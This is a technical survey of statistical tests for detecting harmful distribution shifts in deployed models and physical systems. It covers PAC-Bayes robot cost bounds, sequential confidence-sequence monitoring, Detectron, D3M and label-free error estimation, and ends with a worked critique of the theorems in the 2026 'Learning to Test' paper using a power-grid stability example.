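Whether the condition holds depends on g. If g is the identity function, which discards nothing, the condition is ordinary label shift. A constant function always satisfies the condition, but then Z contains no information and the confusion matrix is not invertible. A function that returns the true outcome also always satisfies it, since Z is then the same for all runs in a class. Such a function exists for any system whose outcome depends only on the context, but anyone who had it would already know which contexts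 lead to violations. Learned representations fall somewhere between the constant function and this one.

Covariate shift holds for the original contexts because of the physics, but it can fail for a representation that merges different contexts. Suppose a representation records only whether an evening is hot. In the baseline, 40% of runs on hot evenings are violations. If hot evenings in the new domain are hotter, the proportion may be 60%, even though each exact temperature still leads to the same outcome as before. The weights for "hot" and "not hot" would then be correct, but the estimated violation rate would be too low.

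Tachet des Combes and colleagues also show a flaw in a once-popular strategy. Many domain adaptation methods train a representation Z to have the same overall distribution in both domains, which forces errors if the class proportions differ. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes in the baseline, where it flags 5% of runs. If Z has the same distribution in the new domain, the classifier flags 5% there too. But if 20% of the new runs are violations, it misclassifies at least 15% of runs there. Such a representation would also erase the difference that an operator's test should detect. The researchers instead match the new distribution of Z to a *reweighted* baseline, using the weights w estimated as above. Three existing algorithms modified in this way outperformed the originals in image classification, most clearly when the class proportions differed a lot.

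To estimate the weights more stably, Tachet des Combes and colleagues replace the matrix inversion with an optimisation that forbids negative values. This is sensible if the assumption holds, but otherwise the operator loses a warning sign such as the −10% in the table above.

Unlabelled contexts allow a partial check of generalised label shift. If the assumption holds, the new distribution of the representation Z must be a mixture of its two baseline distributions, one for stable runs and one for violating runs. For example, if Z has three possible values and the middle one occurs in 20% of both stable and violating runs, it must also occur in 20% of any mixture. If the operator finds 40% in the new contexts, the assumption is false. If the operator finds 20%, the assumption may still be false, because the distribution of Z among stable runs could have changed in a way that looks exactly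 like an increase in violations.

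## 2021 to 2025: testing for harmful change only

A two-sample test raises an alarm even when conditions improve, and an estimate of the new violation rate is accurate only to the extent that the assumption linking the two domains holds. From 2021 onwards, several groups in robotics and machine learning changed the null hypothesis to test only whether performance had fallen below the baseline, and treated every other change as harmless.

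They measure performance by a **loss**, a number between 0 and 1 for each run or prediction, where 0 is best. If L0 and L1 are the average losses in the baseline and the new domain, the hypotheses are

- null hypothesis: L1 ≤ L0 + ε;
- alternative: L1 > L0 + ε,

where ε is the increase that the user will accept. If the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 for a stable run, then L0 and L1 are the violation rates p0 and p1, and L0 + ε corresponds to the tolerance α. The direct way to test this null is to observe losses in the new domain. Two methods from 2021 do that, while three later ones use substitutes computed from the inputs alone.

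### Comparing a robot's costs with a bound

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) studied a robot arm that grasps mugs and a drone that flies between obstacles. The context of a run is the mug and its position for the arm, and the layout of the obstacles for the drone. After each run the robot's sensors measure a cost, for example 0 if the arm lifted the mug and 1 if it did not. The null hypothesis is that the expected cost is no higher in the new domain than in the baseline, so ε = 0.

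To test this, one needs an upper bound on the baseline cost. The counting argument behind the 29 clean runs does not apply if engineers used the same runs to tune the controller, because the controller will then do better on those runs than on fresh ones. Farid and colleagues therefore use a **PAC-Bayes bound** (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The engineers choose a probability distribution over controllers before they see any data, called the prior, and training turns it into another distribution, the posterior. In the standard form of the bound, with probability at least 1 − δ,

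true cost ≤ training cost + √[(KL + ln(2√m / δ)) / 2m].

Both costs are averages over controllers drawn from the posterior, and m is the number of training contexts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training moved the posterior from the prior. Fitting the controller closely to these m contexts makes KL large and the bound loose.

A robot uses one controller drawn from the posterior, so Farid and colleagues need a version of the bound that holds for a single draw. This version uses a different divergence and replaces δ with (δ/2)³ inside the logarithm. With m = 500 and δ = 1%, it adds a margin of at least 14 percentage points, even if training changed nothing. For a controller fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, gives a margin of 7 points. Farid and colleagues report an upper bound of 10% for the arm, which they trained on 500 mugs.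 The printed formula cannot give a value that low, so they presumably used a tighter variant.

One of Farid and colleagues' two detectors raises an alarm if the average cost of n new runs exceeds the bound by more than √(ln(1/δ′) / 2n). The false alarm probability is then at most δ + δ′. For the robot arm, the bound is 10%, δ = 1% and δ′ = 4%, so ten new attempts trigger an alarm only if at least six fail. An exact binomial test would need only four failures, but their rule also works for costs between 0 and 1. When they replaced the mugs with bowls, the detector raised an alarm after four attempts in simulation and after three on the real arm.

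The drone experiment shows the advantage of testing for harmful change rather than any change. Farid and colleagues moved the simulated drone to fields with four randomly placed obstacles, where its average cost was 0.02 lower than in training. Two popular detectors based on the confidence of the controller's outputs raised alarms for 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, each consisting of ten runs, whereas the team's own methods did so for 0.1%.

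Their detectors can also conclude that the new domain is no worse, if the new costs are far enough below a *lower* bound on the baseline cost. If the costs support neither verdict, the output is "unknown". The theorem only limits how often the procedure would give a wrong verdict over repeated samples, although Farid and colleagues describe the error rates as the probability that a given verdict is wrong. The theorem also does not limit how often a harmful change ends in "unknown". On the real drone, ten flights through narrower gaps were not enough to trigger an alarm.

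In another hardware test, a fan blew air at the drone at up to about 5 m/s. At the fan's full speed, the costs rose enough to trigger an alarm. The controller's depth images do not show wind, so a detector that used only those images could not have detected the change. Similarly, an operator who tests only the contexts will miss any harmful condition that they do not record.

The drawback is that the test raises an alarm only after the robot has failed. For future work, Farid and colleagues suggest basing the test on predicted costs.

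### Monitoring losses as they arrive

The robot test fixes the number of new runs in advance. An operator who receives results every day would rather check every day, but repeated checks raise the false alarm rate. Suppose the true rate is exactly at the tolerance and β = 10%. If the operator tests after 100 runs and again after 200, using all the data each time, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 15%, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows.

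*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) solves this with a **sequential test**, which limits the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm. Its strongest version can be explained as a bet.

In an example with a tolerance of 10%, a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on a violation before each run, at odds that would be fair if the violation rate were 10%. With a suitable stake, the capital doubles after each violation and shrinks to 8/9 of its value after each stable run. At a rate of 10%, the expected factor is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average, and at lower rates the gambler loses on average. By Ville's inequality, a capital that does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10. The operator can therefore check after every run, raise the alarm when the capital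 reaches 10, and keep the total false alarm probability at or below 10%. If the true rate is 20%, the alarm comes after about 60 runs on average.

One such bet for every possible average loss gives a **confidence sequence**, a confidence bound that holds at all times simultaneously. At any time, the lower bound is the smallest average loss that the bets have not yet ruled out. The algorithm of Podkopaev and Ramdas has three steps:

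1. Compute an upper confidence bound on the baseline loss L0 from labelled baseline data.
2. After each new outcome, update the lower bound on the new loss L1.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus ε.

A false alarm requires at least one of the two bounds to be wrong, so its probability is at most the sum of their error probabilities. The proof assumes independent observations and a bounded loss, but nothing about how the domain changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that a fixed limit can replace L0 + ε. For stability, this limit would be α.

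The method was tested on images with simulated damage. A neural network trained on clean handwritten digits received blurred, shifted or scribbled-over digits in batches of 50, and an increase of 10 percentage points in its error rate counted as harmful. Only the shifted digits consistently triggered an alarm, although shifting is arguably the mildest of the three changes to a human eye. In a second experiment, which added fog to photographs, only the densest of three fog levels consistently triggered an alarm.

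They also compared their approach with **conformal test martingales**, which use similar bets to detect any sign that the data are not independent draws from one distribution. In a simulated classification problem, the share of one class rose in small steps. A drift from 10% to 45% was harmless under their definition, while a drift from 50% to 85% substantially increased the error rate. The martingales behaved similarly in both cases. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), a later variant by Prinster and colleagues (2025) adapts to mild changes in the inputs and quickly detects harmful ones.

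If conditions keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the average loss over all runs so far, which can delay the alarm. Suppose a grid has had 1,000 runs at a violation rate of 5%, and the rate then jumps to 20%. The overall average reaches 10% only after 500 more runs. An operator can avoid this delay by starting a new test at every time step, but the guarantee then covers only the average time to a false alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) offers another procedure for detecting such jumps, with a shorter expected delay for larger increases in loss.

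These methods all require true outcomes from the new domain, though the outcomes may arrive late and only for some cases. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) builds on the same hypotheses. In prediction-powered inference, statisticians use a model's predictions for many cases and correct their bias with a few true outcomes. This could suit a grid operator who can simulate a few new runs, but it cannot work with contexts alone.

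### Models that agree on the baseline and disagree on the new inputs

Without new outcomes, one can look for inputs for which the baseline data do not determine the prediction. If several models fit the baseline equally well but give different answers for a new input, at most one of the answers is right.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) turned this into a test called Detectron. It takes a classifier already in use and trains a second one of the same type to classify the baseline data correctly but disagree with the first on the new inputs. Classifying the baseline correctly takes priority. With 50 new inputs, each disagreement has a weight of 1/51, so all 50 together count for less than one correct baseline example.

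Ginsberg and colleagues then train further classifiers, up to five in total, to disagree with the original on the inputs where the earlier ones still agree with it. The test statistic is the share of new inputs on which at least one of these classifiers disagrees with the original. To set the threshold, they repeat the procedure 100 times with fresh baseline inputs in place of the new ones. At a test level of 5%, the test raises an alarm when disagreement is higher than in 95% of these repetitions. A second version of the test uses the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the classifiers' averaged predictions.

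The table shows how often the entropy version detected each of three real changes, compared with the best of seven alternatives for that change. Each figure comes from 100 random samples.

| Data | New inputs | Detectron (entropy) | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 10 | 35% | 33% |
| | 50 | 92% | 74% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals (Camelyon17) | 10 | 97% | 42% |
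| | 50 | 100% | 89% |
| Heart patients at other hospitals (UCI) | 10 | 45% | 15% |
| | 50 | 100% | 98% |

The advantage is much larger with 10 new inputs than with 50 for the tissue images and the heart patients, but larger with 50 for the photographs. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) chose Detectron partly for its performance on samples smaller than 100. But these results do not show that the test ignores harmless changes. All three changes in the table reduced the classifier's accuracy, and the threshold limits false alarms only when the new distribution equals the baseline, so the null hypothesis in the experiments is still the point null.

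The accompanying theorem has the same limitation. If a classifier disagrees with the original equally often in both domains, the chance of more disagreements among n new inputs than among n baseline inputs is at most

½ (1 − C(2n, n) / 4ⁿ),

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. For n = 10 this is 41%. By symmetry either side is equally likely to have more disagreements, and the remaining probability belongs to ties. A higher probability proves that the distributions differ, but it does not prove that accuracy fell. The theorem also assumes new inputs that were not used in training. In practice Detectron trains on all of them, because setting some aside would leave too few to test.

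Harmless changes can trigger an alarm if the classifiers are flexible enough. In the running example, a flexible classifier could predict violations for all loads below −3 without losing accuracy on the baseline, which has almost no such loads. If the load then falls sharply, the classifiers can disagree on many new contexts, and the test may raise an alarm even though the system has become safer. Ginsberg and colleagues also warn that Detectron may miss harmful changes if the type of model is too simple.

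Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, set out to make disagreement robust to harmless changes. Their method, D3M, is meant to raise an alarm only if the inputs have changed *and* the model has become less accurate. It works in three stages:

1. Train a neural network whose last layer is a probability distribution over weights, so that one network represents many slightly different classifiers.
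2. Draw many samples of baseline inputs. For each sample, draw K sets of predictions from the network and record the largest share that differs from the network's average prediction.
3. Compute the same number for the new inputs, and raise an alarm if it is above a high percentile of the baseline values.

Unlike Detectron, D3M needs neither retraining nor the original training data once the model is in use. This matters for hospitals, which may not be allowed to keep patient data on every device.

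Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on the same three sources of data and on hospital records, where the model predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They report low false alarm rates when a change did not reduce accuracy, and detection rates competitive with existing methods when it did. The percentile in the third stage fixes the false alarm rate only when nothing has changed, so it does not fully explain the low rates for harmless changes. For those changes, the guarantee relies on further assumptions about the change and the true labels, under which disagreement rises if and only if accuracy falls.

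That link doesn't always hold. Models may disagree about unfamiliar inputs that the one in use classifies correctly, or they may agree and all be wrong. If the baseline contains no violations, for example, every model fitted to it will predict stability almost everywhere, so the models will rarely disagree even if the new contexts are dangerous.

### Estimating the errors instead of observing them

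*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) keeps the sequential framework of Podkopaev and Ramdas but replaces each true error with an estimate. A second model, trained on labelled baseline data, predicts the size of the first model's error from the input alone. This can be easier than improving the first model, because the second model only has to identify the groups of inputs on which the first does badly.

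Averaging the estimated errors works poorly if the estimates are inaccurate. Amoukou and colleagues therefore use them only to sort inputs into two groups. They count an error as high if it exceeds a limit q, and flag an input if its *estimated* error exceeds a second limit. They choose both limits on baseline data to catch as many high errors as possible while keeping the share of false flags below 20%. The null hypothesis is that the proportion of high errors, averaged over time, has not risen by more than ε.

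The test relies on a lower bound for this proportion in the new domain:

share of high errors ≥ share flagged − share flagged by mistake.

The inequality holds because some high errors may go unflagged. The operator can observe the share of inputs flagged in the new domain, but not how many of those flags are mistakes. Amoukou and colleagues assume that false flags make up no larger a share of all inputs than they did in the baseline, so they use the baseline figure in place of the unknown one. If that assumption holds, and confidence sequences are used to account for sampling error, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays at or below the chosen level.

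They concede that this assumption does not always hold exactly, but found only small departures in realistic settings. The proportion of flags that were false stayed similar after simulated changes, almost always below 25%, though occasionally as high as 40%. However, a constant proportion is not enough, because false flags can still grow as a share of all inputs. Suppose 10% of baseline inputs are flagged and one flag in five is false, so false flags make up 2% of all inputs. If 30% are flagged in the new domain and one flag in five is still false, false flags now make up 6%. The bound gives 30% − 2% = 28%, but only 24% of inputs are correctly flagged as high errors.

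The largest experiment simulated more than 7,000 changes in four tabular datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals. The error estimates were poor, explaining only 10% to 26% of the variance in the true errors. Even so, the method detected 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the estimated errors instead detected 67% of the harmful changes, and 41% of the alarms were false. The share of alarms that are false depends partly on how many of the simulated changes were harmful, so it is not the same as the probability of a false alarm. These experiments used a more powerful version of the test, whose guarantee covers only an increase in flagged high errors, not in all high errors.

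The method performed worse on real changes. Amoukou and colleagues trained income classifiers on 2014 US census data from one state at a time and applied them to the other states and to later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false. With averaged estimates, it detected only 1%. In a setting like this, the method would miss about half of the harmful changes, so the absence of an alarm would be weak evidence of safety.

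### A predictor can be right about a failing system

Detectron, D3M and the method of Amoukou and colleagues are all designed to detect when a predictor makes more errors. In the stability problem, the failure occurs in the physical system, whether or not anyone predicted it.

Suppose the operator's predictor in the running example has learned the exact rule that a run is a violation when X exceeds 1.645. The predictor then makes no errors in any domain. After a shift of +1, the violation rate is 26%, but a test for an increase in the predictor's errors should still not raise an alarm.

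Disagreement between models has the same problem. Models that fit the baseline well differ mainly near the limit of 1.645, where a small difference in the learned threshold changes the prediction. After a shift of +4, 99% of runs are violations, but the models would disagree less than in the baseline because only about a quarter as many contexts lie close to the limit.

The methods that observe losses do not have this problem, because the operator can use violations as the loss and needs no predictor. The approach of Amoukou and colleagues can be adapted in a similar way. Instead of a model's error, the second model would estimate η, the size of the excursion, from the context. The limit q would be τ, which the operator has to fix in advance rather than tune for the best detection. The bound then becomes

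p1 ≥ share of new contexts flagged − share of baseline contexts that were flagged but stable.

The table shows this bound for the running example, without sampling error, for one rule that flags contexts above 1 and another that flags contexts above 2.

| Shift of the mean | True p1 | Bound, flagging above 1 | Bound, flagging above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| +0.36 | 10% | 15% | 5% |
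| +0.47 | 12% | 19% | 6% |
| +0.80 | 20% | 31% | 12% |
| +1 | 26% | 39% | 16% |

The first rule breaks the assumption because stable contexts between 1 and 1.645 also become more common as the load rises. Its supposed lower bound is therefore above the true rate, and with enough contexts the operator would almost certainly get a false alarm at the edge of the safe regime. The second rule flags only true violations, so the assumption holds and the bound is valid, but with a tolerance of 10% it misses the unstable system at +0.47. An operator who knew the limit exactly could flag contexts above 1.645 and get the true rate in every row. In practice, the operator has to learn the limit from baseline runs and cannot tell from the new contexts whether the learned limit is too high or too low.

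The final table compares the five methods as published. "Loss" means the robot's cost or the predictor's error.

| Method | Observed in the new domain | False alarms it limits | What the guarantee requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid and colleagues | The cost of each run | Alarms when the average cost has not risen | Independent runs, costs between 0 and 1, and a valid bound on the baseline cost |
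| Podkopaev and Ramdas | True outcomes, possibly delayed | Any alarm, at any time, while the average loss has risen by at most ε | Independent observations and a bounded loss |
| Ginsberg and colleagues (Detectron) | Inputs only | Alarms when the input distribution has not changed | Random samples; detecting *harm* also requires that harmful changes make disagreement easier |
| Amoukou and colleagues | Inputs only | Any alarm, at any time, while the share of high errors has risen by at most ε | False flags no more common than in the baseline |
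| Nguyen and colleagues (D3M) | Inputs only | Alarms when nothing has changed, and when a change is harmless | For harmless changes, that disagreement rises only if accuracy falls |

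## April 2026: the first version of Learning to Test

Most of the label-free tests from 2022 onwards detect that a predictor has become less reliable. In April 2026, Zheng and colleagues posted the first version of *Learning to Test*, which instead addresses the stability of the system itself. They train an **encoder**, a neural network that turns each context into a short **latent code** U, and use the baseline trajectories to make the code reflect how the system behaves. The trained encoder needs only a context, so the operator can compute codes for the new contexts and test the distribution of those codes without running the system. Zheng and colleagues later revised the theory and the test but kept the training method.

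### Training the encoder

The encoder φ maps a context x to a code u = φ(x), which consists of d numbers between 0 and 1. Zheng and colleagues use one number for their simulated systems and eight for a power-grid benchmark. Two more networks take part in the training. One maintains a running summary of the trajectory, the history state h, and the other, the **decoder** ψ, estimates the system's state s from that summary:

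h_{k+1} = r(s_k, h_k, u)

ŝ_k = ψ(h_k)

Here k counts the time steps, and r is the network that updates the history state. Training repeats four steps on small batches of baseline runs:

1. Compute the code of each context.
2. Go through each run step by step, updating the history state and decoding it into an estimate ŝ of each recorded state.
3. Compute a loss from the errors of these estimates and from the distribution of the codes.
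4. Adjust all three networks slightly to reduce the loss.

The loss for a batch of n runs, with Kᵢ recorded states in run i, is

(1/n) Σᵢ (1/Kᵢ) Σₖ ωᵢₖ ‖sᵢₖ − ŝᵢₖ‖² + λ L_reg.

The double sum is the reconstruction loss, a weighted average of squared errors. Dividing by Kᵢ stops long recordings from counting more than short ones. L_reg measures how far the codes are from a uniform distribution, and λ sets its weight (0.01 in the simulated systems).

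The reconstruction loss is meant to make the code informative. When two loads lead to different trajectories, the networks must distinguish the loads to reproduce both, and the code is their only direct information about the context. If contexts differ only in a detail that has no effect on the system, giving them different codes doesn't reduce the loss. The encoder can therefore discard irrelevant coordinates, which add noise to a test on the raw contexts.

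However, reconstruction requires less information from the code than this suggests, because the history state is updated with the *recorded* state s_k rather than the network's own estimate. Consecutive states are usually close together. If the state follows the curve sin(t) and the recordings are 0.05 apart, repeating the last recorded state gives a mean squared error of only 0.25% of the curve's mean square. The networks could therefore reconstruct trajectories well even if the code contained little about the context. Feeding the estimates back instead would make the task harder and the code more important. It would also be closer to the operator's situation, since the operator has no recorded states from the new domain.

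Violations are rare, so a network that predicts ordinary behaviour for every run can achieve a low average error and still miss most of them. Zheng and colleagues therefore use the weights ωᵢₖ to make an error count more when the network underestimates an unstable trajectory. Suppose the limit τ is 1 and the state peaks at 1.2. Estimates of 0.9 and 1.5 both have a squared error of 0.09, but only the estimate of 0.9 makes the violation look stable. With a weight of 2, its weighted error is 0.18.

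### Pushing the codes towards a uniform distribution

Without the term L_reg, the codes could have any distribution. Zheng and colleagues use two methods to push them towards the uniform distribution on [0,1]^d, so that the test can check for departures from a known reference.

For one-dimensional codes, Learning to Test uses the MMD, the distance between distributions that Gretton and colleagues built from average similarities. Each training step draws as many uniform random numbers as there are codes in the batch and uses the squared MMD between the two groups as L_reg. With a Gaussian kernel of width 0.25, the squared MMD from the uniform distribution is 0.31 if every code equals 0.5, 0.26 if the codes fill only the lower half of the interval evenly, and zero if the codes are uniform. Since the MMD changes smoothly when a code moves, the training algorithm can compute which direction to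 move each code.

For the eight-dimensional codes they use a **normalizing flow**, an invertible network F that turns random numbers v with a known density into numbers u with a more complicated one. Because F is invertible, the density of u follows from the change-of-variables formula:

p_U(u) = p_V(F⁻¹(u)) · |det ∇F⁻¹(u)|.

The determinant accounts for how much F stretches or squeezes space around a point. Once the flow fits the codes, the formula estimates their **entropy**, the average of −log p_U(u), which measures how spread out they are. On [0,1]^d, the uniform distribution has the highest possible entropy, which is 0. Codes spread evenly over the lower half of [0,1] have a density of 2 there, so their entropy is −ln 2, about −0.69.

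To make the codes uniform, training should therefore raise the entropy. But the loss that Zheng and colleagues print is the average of −log p_U(u), and they minimise it over both the flow and the encoder. Minimising over the flow is correct because it fits the density to the data. Minimising over the encoder lowers the entropy and bunches the codes together, since the loss is −0.69 for the half-filled interval and 0 for uniform codes. The printed formula therefore has the wrong sign for the encoder's update, though the software behind the experiments may well have the right one.

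Uniformity alone does not make a code useful. Replacing each value of any continuous quantity with the share of baseline values at or below it makes the quantity uniform. An encoder could do this to the outdoor temperature in a system where temperature has no effect, and its codes would be uniform but contain no information about stability. L_reg helps only together with the reconstruction loss.

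### Latent sufficiency and Theorem 1

The theory in the first version rests on **latent sufficiency**, the assumption that the code retains everything about the context that determines whether the run is a violation. Since the context fixes the trajectory, this means that some rule ρ recovers the outcome from the code:

y(X) = ρ(U).

The rule divides the space of codes into a stable zone, where ρ = 0, and a violation zone, where ρ = 1.

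Theorem 1 then uses the **total variation distance** (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set, to measure how far the new codes are from uniform. TV is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if they do not overlap. As Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf explain in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (2026), the two error probabilities of any test of one distribution against another add up to at least 1 − TV. In the running example, the TV between the baseline contexts and those after a shift of −1 is 0.38, so the best guess about the origin of a single context was right (1 + 0.38)/2 = 69% of the time.

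According to the theorem, there is an encoder for which

p1 ≤ α if and only if TV(new codes, uniform) ≤ α/2.

The proof constructs this encoder. For the running example, with its limit of 1.645 and its tolerance of 10%, the construction goes as follows:

1. Divide [0,1] into a stable zone from 0 to 0.95 and a violation zone from 0.95 to 1. The violation zone has length α/2 = 0.05.
2. Send every stable context to the stable zone and every violating context to the violation zone.
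3. Within each zone, spread the new contexts evenly by ranking them. A stable context x gets the code 0.95 × F₀(x), where F₀(x) is the share of stable new contexts at or below x. A violating context gets 0.95 + 0.05 × F₁(x), where F₁ is the same share among violating new contexts.

After a shift of +1, 26% of new runs are violations. The violation zone therefore contains 26% of the codes, although it makes up only 5% of the interval, and the stable zone contains 74% of the codes on 95% of the interval. Because the codes are even within each zone, the only departure from uniformity is this imbalance. The TV is half the sum of the two differences:

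½ (|0.74 − 0.95| + |0.26 − 0.05|) = 0.21.

For a general violation rate the same calculation gives

TV = ½ (|(1 − p1) − (1 − α/2)| + |p1 − α/2|) = |p1 − α/2|.

This distance is at most α/2 exactly when p1 lies between 0 and α, which proves the theorem. The construction gives the violation zone length α/2 rather than α because the distance is the same whether a domain's violation rate is above or below the reference by a given amount. If the zone had length α, a domain with no violations and an unstable domain with a violation rate of 2α would both be at distance α. With length α/2, the reference is in the middle of the safe range, so every unstable domain is farther from it than every safe one.

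### An encoder that nobody can build

The proof is correct, but the operator cannot carry out the construction. The objections below come from an independent check of the theorem, not from published criticism, and readers can verify the arithmetic by hand.

Sending a context to the correct zone requires its true label, which the operator doesn't have for the new contexts. With those labels, the operator could simply count the violations. Spreading the contexts evenly within a zone also requires knowing the distributions of stable and violating contexts in the new domain. For example, a load of 0 gets the code 0.50 if the new domain equals the baseline, but 0.20 after a shift of +1. The encoder in the proof therefore depends on the domain it is meant to help judge.

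The theorem shows that each new domain has a suitable encoder. But the operator needs a single encoder, trained on baseline data, that works for every possible domain, and no such encoder exists. Suppose the load in the new environment is exactly 0 in every run. No run is a violation, so this domain is in the safe regime. But any encoder gives every context the same code, and the TV between a single point and the uniform distribution is 1, far above 0.05.

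Less extreme changes cause the same problem. Suppose training in the running example goes as well as possible and returns u = Φ(x), the share of baseline contexts at or below x. The codes are exactly uniform in the baseline. The rule "violation if u exceeds 0.95" is right for every context in every domain, so latent sufficiency holds perfectly, and the violation zone has the required length of 0.05. The table compares this encoder with the one in the proof; the theorem's limit is 0.05.

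| Shift of the mean | Violation rate p1 | TV from uniform, encoder in the proof | TV from uniform, u = Φ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4% | 0.05 (just inside the limit) | 0.38 |
| 0 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| +0.36 | 10% | 0.05 (at the limit) | 0.14 |
| +0.47 | 12% | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| +1 | 26% | 0.21 | 0.38 |

For u = Φ(x), shifts of −1 and +1 give the same distance, as they did for the MMD on the raw contexts. The code is a one-to-one function of the load, so it preserves every difference between the domains, harmful or not. A shift of about 0.13 in either direction exceeds the limit, although the violation rate after an upward shift of that size is only 6.4%.

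One direction of the theorem still holds. If latent sufficiency holds in the new domain and the violation zone has volume α/2, the new codes fall in that zone with probability p1 and uniform codes with probability α/2. The TV distance is the largest difference in probability over all sets, so it is at least |p1 − α/2|. A distance of at most α/2 therefore implies that p1 ≤ α for any encoder that meets these conditions. But a larger distance does not imply instability. With u = Φ(x), the operator could in principle confirm that very small shifts are safe, but an alarm would only mean that conditions had changed.

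The revised paper states the surviving half as a separate theorem that tolerates some error. If the rule ρ misjudges at most a fraction ε of new runs, a distance of at most α/2 − ε guarantees p1 ≤ α. For example, with α = 10% and ε = 2%, the distance must be at most 0.03. But the operator cannot check ε, because it refers to runs in the new domain. An approximate theorem in the first version also has conditions that refer to the new domain.

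An encoder can be almost perfect in the baseline and still fail this condition. Suppose it handles ordinary loads correctly but gives every load above 4 the same code as a load of 0. Only about 3 in 100,000 baseline contexts exceed 4, so the training data may contain none. After a shift of +4, half of all contexts exceed 4, and the rule would classify those runs as stable even though every one is a violation.

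### Uniform baseline codes give the wrong zone

The training method has a further mismatch with the theorem. L_reg pushes the *baseline* codes toward a uniform distribution. If it succeeds and latent sufficiency holds, the volume of the violation zone must equal p0, the probability that a baseline run is a violation, but the theorem requires this volume to be α/2. Both values are 5% in the running example, but in general they differ.

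Even if the new codes were spread evenly within each zone, the distance from uniform would then be |p1 − p0|. Consider a tolerance of 10% and an alarm whenever this distance exceeds 0.05:

| Baseline rate p0 | The test raises an alarm if p1 is | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | above 7% | False alarms between 7% and 10% |
| 5% | above 10% | None |
| 10% | below 5% or above 15% | False alarms below 5%, missed instabilities between 10% and 15% |

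For p0 = 2%, a threshold of α − p0 = 0.08 would solve the problem. For p0 = 10%, no threshold can, because a new domain without violations would be at distance 0.10 from uniform, while an unstable one with a violation rate of 11% would be at distance 0.01. This case is plausible, since about 10% of the training runs in the simulated systems are violations and the tolerance there is also 10%. Weighting the violating and stable runs differently during training, so that violations make up α/2 of the weighted total, would meet the theorem's requirement.

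### Theorem 2: a finite sample is always at distance 1

Theorem 1 concerns the exact distribution of the new codes, but the operator has only m of them. Theorem 2 of the first version uses their **empirical distribution**, which gives each observed code a probability of 1/m, and compares its TV distance from uniform with a threshold.

Another independent check shows that this test cannot work as written. The empirical distribution gives the set of m observed codes a probability of 1, while the uniform distribution gives it a probability of 0 because a finite set of points has no length. The TV is therefore 1, its maximum, however many codes are observed and even if they really do come from the uniform distribution. With any threshold below 1, the test always raises an alarm, so it detects every instability but has a false alarm probability of 100%.

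Statisticians have long known the fact behind this. Devroye and Györfi (2002) call the empirical distribution a bad estimate in total variation whenever no single point has positive probability under the true distribution. They also cite their earlier proof that more sophisticated estimates cannot solve the problem in general, because for any sequence of estimates there is a distribution from which they stay more than 1/4 away at every sample size. In a related example from Larsson and colleagues, a single observation comes either from the uniform distribution on [0,1] or from a distribution that always returns one unknown number. The total variation distance between the two is 1 whatever that number is, yet no test based on this one observation can do better than chance in the worst case.

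The usual remedy is to divide the space into bins and compare each bin's share of the codes with its volume. Györfi, Van der Meulen and a co-author (1992) present histogram estimates that do converge in total variation under certain conditions. The bins must not be too fine for the sample. *Universal Outlying Sequence Detection for Continuous Observations* (2015) uses a result by Lugosi and Nobel on which divisions of the space are suitable.

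Binning makes the distance informative, but a threshold of α/2 is then too low for small samples. If m codes are uniform and there are b equal bins, the binned distance is still about 0.4 × √((b − 1)/m) on average, by chance. With 20 bins, this is 0.17 for 100 codes and 0.04 for 2,000, compared with a threshold of 0.05. The operator would have to raise the threshold to allow for chance, and would need thousands of contexts to detect a moderate instability. With eight-dimensional codes, even two intervals per coordinate give 2⁸ = 256 bins, and the average chance distance for 2,000 codes is 0.14.

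Fine bins also bring back the problem with harmless changes. With u = Φ(x) and 20 equal bins, a shift of −1 still gives a distance of about 0.38. Using only two bins, the stable zone and the violation zone, avoids this. If latent sufficiency holds and the violation zone has volume α/2, the binned distance is then |p1 − α/2| for every new domain. Even the constant load of 0 gets the right verdict, because its distance of 0.05 is within the limit.

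With these two bins, however, the test only counts the contexts that the encoder and the rule ρ classify as violations. It no longer needs uniform codes, or a distance that treats a fall in violations like a rise. The operator could raise an alarm when the share of predicted violations is significantly above α. Such a test is only as good as the classification of the new contexts, so it has the earlier problem that the learned limit may be too high or too low.

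Replacing the TV with the MMD also gives a usable distance. The MMD depends on averages of smooth functions, so it shrinks towards zero as a sample from the uniform distribution grows. But the limit of α/2 applies only to the TV. An MMD limit also depends on the kernel and on how much the codes of stable and violating runs differ.

### The algorithm tested for any change

The algorithm in the first version used a two-sample test to compare the codes of the new contexts with those of a baseline sample, instead of the test in Theorem 2. This avoided the problem with the TV but returned to a point null, whereas the paper's goal was to test whether the new domain belongs to the safe regime.

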